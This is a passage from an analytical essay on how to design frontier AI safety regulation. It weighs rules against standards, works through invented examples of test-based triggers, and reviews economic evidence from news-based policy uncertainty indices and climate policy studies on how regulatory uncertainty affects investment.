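A government also has to decide how precisely to write its requirements. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when the law gets its content. With a rule, such as "run these tests before release", lawmakers decide what is allowed before people act. With a standard, such as "take reasonable care before release", an official or judge decides afterward. Rules usually cost more to write but less to interpret and apply. If people can find out what a rule requires more cheaply than they can predict how a standard will be applied, they are more likely to comply with the rule.

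Kaplow distinguishes whether a law is settled in advance from how detailed it is, so a complicated rule can still be settled in advance. A trigger based on forty test results would be harder to read than a single compute threshold, but it would leave no more to discretion.

The cost comparison does not clearly favour rules or standards for frontier AI. Writing a good rule is most worthwhile when many people face the same question, but only a few companies build frontier models, which favours standards. However, a court that decides after a catastrophe what reasonable care would have been is too late to prevent it. An official could instead apply the standard before release, but the developer would then have to wait for a decision it cannot easily predict.

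Companies may also try to influence what a standard comes to mean. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, model a regulator who does not know what compliance costs. Under a standard, the regulator can infer those costs from what companies do and then set a more suitable requirement. Companies that guessed wrong have to pay to adjust. Companies that are large relative to the market will also act to influence the final requirement, which they cannot do under a rule. A leading AI developer might, for instance, avoid adopting a cheap security measure so that officials don't learn that every developer could afford it.

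### A trigger that sometimes misses

An invented example brings these arguments together. A new type of model is equally likely to pose low or high danger. The table shows the total benefit to society minus any harm.

| Policy | If danger is low | If danger is high | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed mild rule | 10 | −30 | −10 |
| Fixed strict rule | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Discretion | 10 | 4 | 7, less the investment lost to uncertainty |
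| Contingent rule with a perfect test | 10 | 4 | 7 |

Under discretion, officials learn how dangerous the models are and then pick the better rule. The result averages 7, which is 3 more than the best fixed rule achieves. This difference is the option value in Fisher's formula. Discretion is therefore better than the fixed strict rule only if the investment it drives away is worth less than 3.

The contingent rule is mild unless a published test finds high danger, in which case the strict rule applies. Now suppose that the test misses high danger with probability m. The average becomes

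½ × 10 + ½ × [4(1 − m) − 30m] = 7 − 17m

This is better than the fixed strict rule only if m is below 3/17, or about 18%. If the test misses one dangerous type of model in ten, the trigger averages 5.3. If it misses one in four, the average is 2.75, and the legislature should have kept the strict rule for everyone. The case for a published trigger thus depends on how accurate its test is and how bad the worst outcome could be. If undetected danger caused a loss of 300 instead of 30, the trigger would be better only if m were below about 2%.

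If the test also wrongly finds high danger with probability f, the average is 7 − 17m − 3f, so a miss lowers the average nearly six times as much as a false alarm. A legislature would gain by cutting the miss rate from 15% to 5% even if half of all harmless models then fell under the strict rule.

Discretion looks better than the trigger only if officials notice dangers that the test misses. If they rely on the same test, discretion leads to the same mistakes and also reduces investment. If the test misses 15% of dangers and officials miss only 5%, their judgement is worth 1.7, and discretion is better as long as the lost investment is less than that.

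The example somewhat favors the contingent rule because it assumes that the trigger deters no investment. Developers still don't know which rule their model will face. They can test the model themselves, but some might delay investing until a rival's model has gone through first.

A test may also become less accurate over time, as developers learn how to pass it or models acquire abilities it does not cover. The statute could restore the strict rule whenever independent checks find that the test misses more than a stated share of dangerous models. Such checks would require models already known to be dangerous.

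Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) wrote in *From Principles to Rules* that tests for dangerous capabilities did not yet have best practices and were far from a rigorous science. This judgement about the field in 2024 is not an estimate of m, but it gives no reason to assume that a test would meet the 18% limit.

### Principles first, rules later

Because of this immaturity, Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments begin with broad principles, such as a duty to keep frontier AI systems "safe and secure", and replace them with more specific rules as knowledge improves. In the meantime, regulators would supervise developers closely. A developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough. Some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. Regulators would also need considerable discretion to correct bad practices.

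They want some requirements to be specific from the start. For example, governments can already specify what information developers must report. To prevent misuse, they suggest that standards bodies set a goal, such as a certain level of resistance to attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and let developers choose the method. A published goal could stay in place while the techniques for meeting it changed, giving developers some of the benefits of commitment.

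The proposal rests on seven stated assumptions. They include that the risks are poorly understood, that safety practices are new, that developers are best placed to improve those practices, that regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules, and that developers' incentives do not match the public interest. The assumption most relevant to predictability is that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty, because there are few of them and they have millions of customers and market values in the billions.

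Frontier AI companies are rich enough to survive an unpleasant surprise, but uncertainty can still affect their decisions. A rich company has as much reason as a poor one to put off buying security measures that the law may never require.

On safety spending, Schuett and colleagues argue that principles encourage developers to invent better methods, whereas detailed rules reward them for following prescribed ones. This is plausible if developers expect regulators to recognise good work. But if developers expect each improvement to become next year's minimum standard, they have a reason to hold back, as Kotowski and colleagues describe. Officials based in a developer's offices would be more likely to notice this, so the proposal depends heavily on close supervision.

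Promising more specific rules later also creates a time-inconsistency problem, because officials who have discretion can usually find a reason to keep it a little longer. A statute could set a date by which the regulator must publish rules or explain to the legislature why it cannot. Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rule-based approach might be better from the start if adequate safety measures existed, people other than developers could improve them equally well, and legal certainty were a key aim. They note that US nuclear regulation largely moved in the opposite direction, from concrete rules written by the regulator's own experts to a more principle-based approach.

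*Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, first released in January 2026, gives a different reason for leaving some questions open. It argues that some uncertainty about the EU's AI Act is necessary because officials and companies learn by resolving it. Much of this learning would happen in regulatory sandboxes, where a company develops a system under an authority's supervision. In the paper's main example, a small firm building recruitment software works out with the authority what counts as sufficient fairness or human oversight. They write a joint report that others can use, and the European Commission can eventually revise the requirements based on many such cases.

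The paper accepts that uncertainty makes firms hesitate to invest, and treats legal certainty as the long-term aim. Its argument gives a reason to leave the content of a requirement partly open, but no reason to leave companies guessing about when the law starts or whether it will survive the next election. Officials learn from supervised work and shared reports. Under a vague law without these, companies would face the uncertainty and officials would learn very little.

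Trial and error is also riskier with frontier AI than with recruitment software. A firm that misjudges fairness in a sandbox can correct the software before anyone relies on it, but a mistake by frontier AI developers or officials might cause a catastrophe. Both proposals are therefore compatible with a good deal of commitment. A legislature could fix the start date, the goal and the timetable for revision, and ban the most dangerous conduct, while officials and developers worked out the remaining details.

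### Whether mild rules last

The fixed mild rule in the example may not stay fixed, which the table does not show. If the danger proved high, no sensible government would keep a rule that yields −30 when it could have one that yields 4. Developers can foresee this. So a rule too mild to prevent a crisis may itself be unpredictable, because the crisis will bring abrupt change. Winter and Bullock make the related point that catastrophic failures can "invite regulatory backlash".

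The history of American savings banks offers some evidence that regulatory leniency can be fragile. During a crisis, regulators granted lenient treatment of goodwill to avoid the cost of closing failing banks. That treatment later ended suddenly and ruined companies that had relied on it. The case does not show that leniency caused the crisis or that a stricter rule would have lasted longer.

Whether the argument holds depends on the yearly chance of a crisis (c), the chance that a crisis leads to an overhaul of the law (k), and the yearly chance of an overhaul for any other reason (r). The total yearly chance of an overhaul is then roughly ck + r. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that k is two-thirds. Under a mild rule, c is 6% and r is 1%, so the chance of an overhaul is 5% a year, or about 40% over ten years. Under a strict rule, c is 1.5%. If r is still 1%, the chance is 2% a year,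 or about 18% over ten years. But if companies lobby hard against the strict rule and r rises to 6%, the chance is 7% a year, or about 52% over ten years, and the mild rule is likely to last longer.

The argument holds only if the strict rule makes a crisis less likely, legislators respond to a crisis by changing the law substantially, and political opposition does not make the strict rule just as fragile as the mild one. The first condition might fail if the crisis came from a developer in another country or from a danger that nobody had thought to regulate. The argument explains investment only if companies also expect the crisis soon enough to care. Under the mild rule, a data centre that pays for itself in three years faces only about a 14% chance of an overhaul of the law in that time. Whether or not these conditions hold, the more direct objection to a rule that fails to prevent a crisis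 is the harm that the crisis does.

Even if a mild rule and a strict rule were equally likely to change, the regulator would probably tighten the mild one if it failed and relax the strict one if it proved unnecessary. Investors wait when they fear bad news, such as a tighter rule. The chance of a looser rule gives a company little reason to delay a project that is profitable under the strict one, unless building early would lock it into the stricter terms.

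A legislature can also make the response to a crisis more predictable by writing it in advance. The law might require developers to suspend similar models for 60 days after a serious incident while investigators report, and require a new vote for any longer restriction. Developers could then plan for a known response, and officials could act on the first day without having to invent a policy, though a frightened legislature could still go further.

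## What news-based uncertainty indices show

Theory explains why uncertain rules might delay investment, but not how large the effect is. To estimate its size, economists need to know how uncertain policy was in each past month. No official statistic records this, so many studies infer it from newspapers.

### How the Economic Policy Uncertainty index works

The best-known measure is the Economic Policy Uncertainty index. Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016) built it in *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* by searching ten large American newspapers. An article counts if it contains "economic" or "economy", "uncertain" or "uncertainty", and at least one of six policy terms: "Congress", "deficit", "Federal Reserve", "legislation", "regulation" or "White House". Variants such as "regulatory" also count.

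A raw count would rise whenever newspapers published more articles, so Baker and colleagues divide each newspaper's monthly count by the total number of articles it published that month. They then divide this share by its standard deviation over 1985–2009, a measure of how much it varied, so that a newspaper with erratic coverage doesn't dominate. Finally, they average the results across the ten newspapers and rescale the average so that its mean for 1985–2009 is 100.

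In an invented example, 20 of a newspaper's 4,000 articles qualify in one month, a share of 0.5%. If that share has a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, the newspaper contributes 0.5 ÷ 0.2, or 2.5. If the ten newspapers average 3 that month and their long-run mean is 2, the index is 150. This means that newspapers wrote about policy uncertainty about 50% more often than usual, not that the range of possible policies was 50% wider.

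To check the method, student readers at the University of Chicago judged 12,009 articles from 1900 to 2012, using a 65-page guide. All the articles already mentioned the economy and uncertainty, so the main question was whether the uncertainty concerned policy. Baker and colleagues tested about 32,000 combinations of 15 candidate policy terms against the students' judgments and kept the one with the lowest combined rate of false alarms and misses. They left out "tax" partly because it wrongly let in articles like a report on bond prices that mentioned tax-exempt securities.

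From 1985 to 2012, the readers' version of the index and the computer's version had a correlation of 0.86, where 1 means they moved together perfectly. Some of this agreement is automatic, because both versions use the computer's count of articles about economic uncertainty. More reassuringly, the gap between them had almost no relation to economic growth. Political slant also seems to matter little, since an index based on the five most Republican-leaning newspapers and one based on the five most Democratic-leaning newspapers had a correlation of 0.92.

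The index does not rise with every political crisis. Newspapers published more than 8,000 articles about the US government shutdowns of 1995–96, but only 1% of them mentioned both the economy and uncertainty, and the index showed no large spike. From 1985 to 2014, about 17% of the qualifying articles touched on regulation, compared with 46% for taxes and government spending, so most of what the index measures is not closely related to safety law.

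### Evidence from individual firms

If policy uncertainty reduces investment, firms that depend on the government should cut back more than other firms when the index rises. Baker and colleagues measured this dependence mainly by the share of an industry's revenue that comes from federal purchases. That share is 78% for makers of guided missiles and space vehicles, 21% for engineering services and very small for most industries.

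They then followed the quarterly investment of more than 21,000 listed US firms from 1985 to 2012. Their statistical model removes lasting differences between firms, along with anything that affects all firms equally in the same quarter, such as a general recession. What remains is roughly

change in investment rate = −0.032 × change in the logarithm of the index × exposure

Between 2006 and 2012 the index rose by 135%, or 0.856 in logarithms. For a firm that makes a quarter of its sales to the federal government, the formula implies a one-time drop of about 0.7 percentage points in quarterly investment as a share of capital (0.032 × 0.856 × 0.25). The median firm invested 4.2% of its capital in a quarter, so the drop is about one sixth of normal investment.

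A firm might also cut investment because it expects to sell less to the government, which would be a level effect rather than an uncertainty effect. Baker and colleagues therefore controlled for actual and forecast federal purchases, and the result barely changed. This makes uncertainty a much more convincing explanation, but only for government spending.

The evidence on regulation comes from narrower versions of the index. Financial firms, which sell very little to the government, invested less when newspapers wrote more about uncertainty over financial regulation. Health-care firms did the same when newspapers wrote more about uncertainty over health policy. Both are closer to frontier AI companies than missile makers are, because new laws can change what they may sell. But the estimated effects for 2006 to 2012 were modest in most sectors, with health care the exception at 2.9%. The test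 also doesn't control for how costly firms expected the new rules to be, so a hospital company could have invested less because it was quite sure the Affordable Care Act would reduce its profits.

Huseyin Gulen and Mihai Ion (2016) examined whether the effect is stronger when firms cannot undo an investment, as the theory predicts. They found that doubling the index is associated with an average fall of 8.7% in quarterly investment rates, according to *Research examines negative impact of economic policy uncertainty* (2017), a summary from Gulen's university, Purdue. The fall is relative, so a firm that would have invested 4.2% of its capital in a quarter would invest about 3.8%. They used an earlier form of the index, which combines the newspaper count with expiring tax laws and disagreement among economic forecasters.

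Gulen and Ion found a significantly stronger effect at firms whose investments are harder to reverse. The effect grew over the first four or five quarters and could last for up to eight, after which firms made up for investment they had put off. One would expect this pattern if firms were waiting for news, but it isn't conclusive, because industries with specialised equipment may also suffer more in recessions. For frontier developers, the finding suggests a larger than average effect on training runs, unless competition pushes them to go ahead anyway.

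Gulen also said that uncertainty around regulators' decisions "can be just as damaging as making the wrong decision". This is close to the claim that predictability matters as much as strictness, but the published estimates show only how investment changes when uncertainty doubles, not how it changes under a bad rule.

### What follows a rise in the index

Baker and colleagues also looked at the economy as a whole. They used a vector autoregression, a model that predicts each variable from the recent values of all the variables, to trace what usually follows an unexpected rise in the index. They estimated that after a rise of 90 points, the increase in the index's average from 2005–2006 to 2011–2012, gross investment falls by about 6% at its low point, industrial production by 1.1% and employment by 0.35%. Data from 12 countries gave similar results.

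These figures describe what tends to follow a rise in the index, and Baker and colleagues avoid claiming that the rise is the cause. A weak economy also creates policy uncertainty, because governments respond with emergency measures and then argue about them. The results can be read in three ways. Uncertainty may harm the economy directly. Bad economic news may raise uncertainty, which then makes a downturn worse. Or uncertainty may do no harm, and the index may simply reflect bad news that the rest of the model misses. Baker and colleagues find the last reading hard to reconcile with their firm-level evidence.

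Even so, bad news in general seems to account for a good part of the estimate. When Baker and colleagues added a survey of consumer confidence to the model, the estimated fall in industrial production shrank by about a third, and by about half when they let confidence move first. The 6% figure for investment is therefore better understood as an upper range for the effect of policy uncertainty than as a central estimate. They note, however, that it could be too low because markets may react to coming uncertainty before newspapers write about it.

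### The index in 2025 and 2026

US policy uncertainty was very high by this measure in late 2025 and early 2026. The *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index* on FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's data service, lists the newspaper index at 320 in September 2025, 290 in December and 387 in January 2026. The January figure is almost four times the 1985–2009 average.

The version that adds tax and forecast data was lower, at 205 in December 2025, about 266 from January to March 2026, and 212 in April, according to FRED's *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for United States*. If Gulen and Ion's estimate still held, the rise from December to January would be associated with investment rates about 3% lower.

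Readings over short periods are much less reliable. FRED also carries a daily index, which rose from 195 on 4 September 2026 to 710 two days later, then fell to 264 by 8 September. The peak fell on the Labor Day weekend, when newspapers publish less and a handful of articles can move the ratio, so it is probably noise. Weekly averages can also swing widely. FRED's fell from 428 to 267 in four weeks in the summer of 2025.

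The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which represents businesses, commissioned the consultancy Oxford Economics to estimate what this uncertainty costs. ICC's *The cost of policy uncertainty on investment* states that policy uncertainty "erased" the equivalent of $202 billion in business investment across ten major economies in 2025, and that the losses could double in 2026 if volatility intensifies. Oxford Economics describes the work in *The Cost of Uncertainty* (2026), and also modelled a favourable scenario for 2026 in which policy becomes clearer.

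The $202 billion is the gap between actual investment and what a model predicts would have happened otherwise. Oxford Economics calls it "lost or delayed" investment, so "erased" is too strong a word, because firms may still make the delayed part. The effect of uncertainty is also hard to separate from that of tariffs. In a 2025 ICC survey, uncertainty overtook tariffs as the leading constraint on business investment, but a company that has just paid one tariff and fears another has both higher costs and less certainty, and either could make it cautious.

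### An index of uncertainty about AI

A national uncertainty index does not separate AI from other industries. *The Macroeconomic Effects of AI Uncertainty* (Reyes, 2026) presents an index for AI alone. Reyes started with 34,187 articles that the Factiva news database classifies as being about AI, then kept only those from 20 American, British and other European outlets. An article counts if it contains an AI term, an economic term such as "growth" or "jobs", and an uncertainty term such as "unpredictable", "volatile" or "risk". Reyes scales the index using the method of Baker and colleagues, with 2016–2022 as the base period.

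Unlike the Economic Policy Uncertainty index, the AI Uncertainty Index does not require articles to contain a policy term, so an article about whether chatbots will replace accountants can qualify without mentioning a law. On its *AI Uncertainty Index* page, ESCoE, the research centre that publishes the index, describes its subject as uncertainty about AI's economic effects. Regulation sometimes moves the index. It rose after President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, when journalists wrote about how far the order would reach and how officials would enforce it. But it also rose when OpenAI released GPT-4 and when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Reyes lists 36 notable AI events from the period. Governments had a part in only about a third of them, and that third includes summits and spending plans. The index's correlation with the Economic Policy Uncertainty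 index is only 0.2. A rise in the AI Uncertainty Index is therefore poor evidence that AI law has become harder to predict.

Reyes also did less checking than Baker and colleagues. Reyes's manual review of 120 articles confirmed that the software had separated them and recorded their details correctly, but it did not test whether the articles expressed uncertainty.

The main difficulty is that the same event can make people both more hopeful about AI and less certain about it. To separate the two, Reyes built a second index of articles about AI and the economy, whether or not they mention uncertainty. The two are related by

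uncertainty index = 4.68 + 0.93 × general index + residual

If the general index is at 300, the formula predicts an uncertainty index of about 284. An actual reading of 300 would leave a residual of 16, which means articles on AI and the economy mentioned uncertainty more often than usual that month. Reyes uses this residual as an instrument, a variable that should move with AI uncertainty but not with the other forces acting on the economy.

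The general index explains 99% of the variation in the uncertainty index. The uncertainty index by itself is therefore almost entirely a measure of how much newspapers write about AI and the economy, and the results depend on the remaining 1% of its variation.

With this instrument, a typical unexpected rise in AI uncertainty goes with an immediate fall of about 1.1% in US share prices and almost 0.2% in hours worked. Wages fall by about 0.1% at first and nearly 0.2% later. Employment hardly changes. The model does not include investment. The estimates use only 112 months of data, and Reyes reports 68% confidence bands, which would exclude the true value about a third of the time even if the model were right.

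When Reyes instead used the months in which the index was in its top 5%, share prices rose by about 0.6%. Reyes attributes the difference to good news about productivity, which this simpler method doesn't filter out. That is plausible, and an index of AI policy uncertainty could have the same problem. A startling new model can make AI look more profitable and prompt calls for regulation in the same week. Investment and uncertainty would then rise together, even if uncertainty were holding investment back. The bias probably runs the other way in economy-wide data, since recessions reduce investment and lead to disputes about policy.

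A newer version, in the August policy brief *Uncertainty* (Reyes, 2026), keeps the residual only for months with a separately dated AI event, a method borrowed from the climate policy study by Gavriilidis and colleagues. The immediate fall in share prices shrinks to about 0.3% and then fades, while the results for wages and hours are much the same as before. Reyes thinks AI uncertainty weakens workers in wage negotiations, because nobody knows which of their tasks machines will take over, and concludes that it does not mainly lead firms to postpone hiring or investment. If Reyes is right, we can learn little from these results about whether unclear safety law delays investment in AI.

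### AI policy news and share prices

*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) comes closer to AI policy, though indirectly. Shen collected 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 that contain both an AI term and a risk term. A statistical program grouped their vocabulary into 18 topics, and Shen kept the 14 with enough articles that were actually about AI risk. Shen then compared the words in each topic with the definitions in the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts AI risks into seven domains.

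One of these domains, misinformation, matched only one topic, which covers elections, government policy, AI regulation and online platforms. The matching procedure assigned 36% of that topic to misinformation and the rest to other domains. The daily misinformation factor is 0.36 times the sum of the topic's shares in the day's articles, so if two articles are each half about the topic, the factor is 0.36. Despite its name, the factor measures how much the newspaper wrote about AI and politics.

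Shen estimated how strongly each company's shares moved with unexpected rises in the factor, then compared their returns in the following month. The most exposed fifth of shares earned 0.49 to 0.57 percentage points more per month than the least exposed fifth, after adjusting for standard explanations of share returns. Factors for privacy, misuse and socioeconomic harm showed no reliable effect.

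To interpret this, Shen looked at what was happening when the factor peaked, and found events such as the passage of the EU's AI Act, American executive orders, voluntary safety commitments by AI companies and the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI safety. Shen infers that a rise in the factor generally means clearer AI policy. On this reading, shares with high exposure to the factor do well when policy becomes clearer and badly when it becomes less clear, and investors want a higher return for bearing that risk.

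This would matter for frontier AI because even a developer racing its rivals has to raise money. If investors demand higher returns from companies exposed to unclear policy, uncertainty makes those companies' investments more expensive even when they don't delay them.

However, a burst of articles about AI law could equally mean that the law is in doubt. Every article in the sample contains a word related to risk or uncertainty, and companies don't yet know what a bill will require while legislators are still negotiating it. Shen counts executive orders on AI among the events that made policy clearer, whereas Reyes treats the October 2023 order as a source of uncertainty. They could both be partly right, because an order can make it clear that the government will act without specifying what it will require.

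The returns offer some support for Shen. If a rise in the factor meant more uncertainty, high-exposure shares would do well in bad times, and investors should accept a lower return on them rather than demand a higher one. But this argument relies on the returns to interpret the factor, so the same returns can't also confirm the theory.

It is also harder to credit the extra return to exposure because the gap in exposure between the top and bottom fifths shrinks by about 95% in the following month, which is when Shen measures the returns. Shen also finds that high-exposure companies tend to have faster-growing assets, and connects this with Gulen and Ion's result. But this finding only describes which companies are exposed, and does not show that they invest more when policy becomes clearer.

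### What newspapers count as uncertainty

These indices all measure what journalists write, which can differ from what companies believe. Of the articles about policy uncertainty that the Chicago students read, only 5% were mainly about uncertainty falling. A developer may be greatly relieved when a regulator finally publishes its tests, but newspapers may hardly mention it.

Baker and colleagues compared their index with the Federal Reserve's Beige Book, which summarises the views of business contacts around the country. Mentions of policy uncertainty in the two have a correlation of 0.54. The newspaper index spiked at the height of the financial crisis in late 2008, but business contacts did not begin to mention policy uncertainty more often until the second half of 2009. They almost never mentioned uncertainty about monetary policy, a frequent subject in newspapers. The gap between newspapers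 and businesses could be wider for AI law, which directly affects only a few developers. Their lawyers can read every draft of a bill, and may be calmer or more worried than the press.

The indices also include uncertainty about the effects of policies, as well as doubt about which rules will come. The student readers found that 68% of the articles on policy uncertainty discussed what the government would do or when, 10% discussed who would decide, and 47% discussed the economic effects of policies, including policies already in place (an article could fall into more than one group). A strict law can therefore raise the index even after it has passed, because a company may know exactly what the law requires and still not know how it will affect its business.

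Before a law passes, the indices can't separate fear of a strict rule from doubt about whether it will pass. Suppose a bill would cost a developer $200 million. If the bill has a 95% chance of passing, the expected cost is $190 million, with a standard deviation of about $44 million. If the chance is 50%, the expected cost falls to $100 million and the standard deviation rises to $100 million. The developer faces a stricter rule on average in the first case and much more uncertainty in the second. Journalists might still use the word "uncertain" equally often in both cases, and the index would then be the same.

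A study that relies on a news-based uncertainty index alone would attribute any fall in investment to uncertainty, even if the strictness of the proposed rules caused it. If journalists tend to call strict proposals uncertain, such studies will overstate what a legislature could gain by making its rules more predictable without making them milder.

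## Studies that separate strictness from uncertainty

To separate the effects of strictness and uncertainty, researchers need a field where the two often change separately, and most have used environmental policy.

In many fields, bad news and uncertainty come together. A recession lowers a firm's expected sales and also makes them harder to predict. Climate policy is different, as Gavriilidis and colleagues point out, because a change toward either stricter or looser policy can reduce uncertainty or increase it. The United States has changed direction often enough to provide many cases of each kind. Environmental policy is also practical to study because patent offices classify inventions by technology, so researchers can count the ones that reduce pollution.

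Even here, strictness and uncertainty can be hard to separate. Bettarelli, Furceri and Pisano studied 37 economies from 1990 to 2020 and found that carbon taxes and emissions trading schemes tend to be stricter when uncertainty is higher. In a study that doesn't account for strictness, some of the effects of a carbon tax could therefore look like effects of uncertainty.

### Uncertainty about American climate policy

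Gavriilidis and colleagues built a newspaper index of climate policy uncertainty, but the index alone cannot establish cause and effect. They therefore searched government records from 1985 to 2019 for events that changed policy uncertainty and had mainly political or climate-related causes. They found 146, including 56 legislative actions, 40 regulatory actions, 22 presidential actions and 20 events connected with international agreements.

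For each event, they counted the climate-policy articles that four leading newspapers published on that day and the next, and subtracted the number from the two days before. This gives a rough measure of how much the event surprised the press. They then coded the event as +1 if it made policy stricter, −1 if it made policy milder and 0 if it did neither, and removed the part of the coverage that this code explains. Suppose that tightenings usually bring six extra articles per thousand, and one particular bill brings nine. The remaining three would count as a rise in uncertainty. (These numbers are invented.)

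The table sorts six of the events they discuss.

| | Uncertainty rose | Uncertainty fell |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter policy | March 2009: members of Congress introduce a national cap on emissions. Late 2016: the government completes a rule on methane waste. | |
| Milder policy | June 2017: the United States announces its withdrawal from the Paris agreement. September 2019: the government revokes California's power to set stricter vehicle standards. | July 1997: the Senate votes for a resolution against joining treaties that bind only developed countries. February 2016: the Supreme Court suspends a plan to regulate power-plant emissions. |

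The empty cell is for strict measures that also resolved uncertainty, the case an AI legislature would most like to know about. The other 140 events may include such measures. But the study's evidence about uncertainty comes from a country where strict climate rules have seldom looked permanent, so we can learn little from it about how companies respond to a strict rule they expect to last.

After removing the direction of policy from the series, Gavriilidis and colleagues estimated what happens when uncertainty rises by 50%, about as much as it rose over the 2016–2020 election cycle. National output falls by about 0.5% and private investment by nearly 2%, while unemployment rises by 0.2 percentage points. Industrial production is lowest after two years, when it is down about 0.7%. Public investment hardly changes, which fits their view that they are measuring uncertainty, because news of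 an actual policy change should have affected government spending too.

Data on 11,871 listed companies give similar results. On average, investment falls by 2%, spending on research and development by 1.6%, sales by 1% and employment by 0.7%. Companies respond more strongly when their managers talk about climate more than usual in calls with investors. A one-standard-deviation increase in such talk goes with a further 0.8% fall in investment after two years and a further 0.3% fall in research spending after one. After three years, however, these more exposed companies spend more on research than they otherwise would have, perhaps because they have begun to adapt.

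A news-based study that does not separate strictness from uncertainty can overstate or understate the harm from uncertainty. When Gavriilidis and colleagues did not remove the effects of strictness, the estimated effects of uncertainty on production and unemployment became noticeably smaller. One likely reason is that the events include both tightenings and loosenings, whose differing direct effects on the economy blur the result.

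The method for removing strictness is crude because minor and major tightenings are both coded +1, so some of the remaining coverage may reflect how important an event was. Gavriilidis and colleagues found similar results when they gave more weight to legally binding actions and to events with heavier coverage. The results also changed little when they left out particular types of events, and then each single event in turn. One unusual episode is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but a bill that frightened companies because it was unusually harsh could still count partly as uncertainty.

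Climate policy uncertainty also raises commodity prices by about 2.9% and consumer prices by about 0.2%. The Federal Reserve therefore has less reason to cut interest rates than after other kinds of policy uncertainty, which tend to lower prices. In a simulation where it cut them anyway, industrial production largely held up. AI developers would also go without such rate cuts, so in this respect the climate estimates are more relevant to them than estimates for economic policy uncertainty in general.

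### Building before the rule arrives

Companies in mining, oil and gas extraction, and utilities are an exception. Their investment rises in the short term after uncertainty increases, while their research spending falls particularly sharply. Gavriilidis and colleagues suggest that these companies may be hurrying to complete polluting projects before stricter rules arrive. Economists call this the "green paradox", in which the threat of future climate policy can increase pollution now because owners of fossil fuels want to sell them before it restricts sales.

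Higher prices could also explain the increase in drilling. Commodity prices rise immediately in the same estimates, which gives oil companies good reason to drill more, whatever they expect from Congress. The study also finds no green paradox for the country as a whole. Total emissions hold steady at first and then fall, roughly in line with economic activity.

Whether AI developers would hurry in the same way depends on whether acting early protects them from the new rule. Suppose a developer could train a model now for 100 and earn 130 from it, a profit of 30. If it waits a year, cheaper chips will reduce the cost to 80, so its profit will be 50, worth 45.5 today. If it expects no new law, the developer waits. Now suppose the legislature may pass a cap that forbids new training runs of this size but exempts existing models. Training now still yields a profit of 30, while waiting yields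 nothing if the cap passes. The developer trains immediately if it thinks the chance of a cap is above about 34%.

If the cap would also forbid the use of existing models, the developer waits no matter how likely the cap is, because a model trained now might become worthless. Uncertainty about the same law can therefore speed up a project or delay it, depending on whether the law would cover existing models.

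Developers have the strongest incentive to hurry when they are certain a cap is coming. If a legislature announces a strict rule two years ahead and exempts everything built before it takes effect, its plans are very predictable, but developers have two years to build under the exemption. This kind of rush is therefore mostly a response to expected strictness, and making the rule more predictable could make the rush worse.

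Frontier developers might not be able to bring much training forward, since companies that already build as fast as they can get chips and electricity cannot easily go faster. They could more easily bring forward a release by cutting pre-release tests short. If a law exempted models released before a certain date, the last few weeks before that date could be unusually dangerous. A developer might also publish a model's weights while doing so was still legal, and no later law could recall them.

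A legislature could reduce the rush by applying the law to every model in use, regardless of when its developer trained it. But this would impose new requirements on companies that had invested in good faith under the old rules, and the fear of such laws would discourage investment long before anyone proposed one. As a compromise, the law could exempt older models from requirements about training but still require their owners to protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. Developers would then gain less by finishing training early, and the most important protections would cover every model that its developer still controls.

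### Clean-technology projects

Nowzohour and Noailly (2026), in *Environmental policy uncertainty and cleantech FDI*, study companies that environmental policy is supposed to help. Their quarterly data cover new clean-technology facilities in the United States from early 2007 to early 2019, including those built by foreign companies (foreign direct investment, or FDI). They also built two indices from newspapers, one measuring how much attention environmental policy receives and the other measuring how uncertain it is.

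Investment rises when environmental policy gets more attention, but a one-standard-deviation rise in uncertainty eliminates about 75% of the resulting increase in the number of projects and about half of the resulting increase in capital spending. If policy would otherwise have brought 20 extra projects, about five would remain. The 75% applies only to these extra projects, not to all clean-technology investment, most of which might have gone ahead anyway.

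The difference between 75% and 50% suggests that uncertainty discourages smaller projects more than larger ones. This would fit the Brookings argument that uncertainty hurts small firms most, though a small project can belong to a large company. Nowzohour and Noailly also find that the effect lasts at least two years and is substantially stronger for foreign investors, who may find it harder to judge American politics from a distance.

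Analyses of individual countries and firms support the general finding, but their results for capital spending are less robust than those from national totals. The evidence that uncertainty reduces the number of projects is therefore stronger than the evidence that it halves the extra capital spending. *Does Environmental Policy Uncertainty Hinder Investments Towards a Low-Carbon Economy?* (Noailly, Nowzohour and van den Heuvel, 2022) similarly found that clean-technology startups were less likely to receive venture capital when environmental policy was more uncertain.

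The amount of news coverage is also a poor measure of strictness, because newspapers write a great deal about environmental policy both when governments strengthen it and when they scrap it. The 75% figure therefore compares the effect of uncertainty with the usual effect of policy being in the news, and does not show how much stricter a law would have to be to make up for being uncertain.

### Strictness, stability and flexibility

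Economists at the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, have tried to measure several properties of environmental policy separately. *Environmental Policy Design Characteristics and Technological Innovation* (Johnstone, Haščič and Kalamova, 2010) uses patents to study which general features of a country's environmental policy encourage invention. *Environmental Policy Design for Technological Innovation and Economic Growth* (Johnstone and Haščič, 2012) narrows these features to strictness, predictability and flexibility (how much room companies have to find new ways of meeting a goal).

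*Environmental policy stringency and technological innovation* (Johnstone, Haščič and colleagues, 2012) found that countries with stricter environmental policy produced more environmental patents, using data on 77 countries from 2001 to 2007. The Haščič and colleagues study of flexibility found that flexibility had a positive effect beyond that of strictness. It measured flexibility by asking executives to rate from 1 to 7 how many options they had for complying with environmental rules. The same survey measured strictness, so an executive's general opinion of the government could have affected both scores.

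For predictability, the OECD researchers looked at government spending on environmental research. They measured how large this spending was and how much it fluctuated in 23 countries between 1986 and 2007, which allows a direct comparison:

| Change in public research spending | Change in environmental patents |
|---|---|
| Level rises by 10% | Up 2.6–3.9% |
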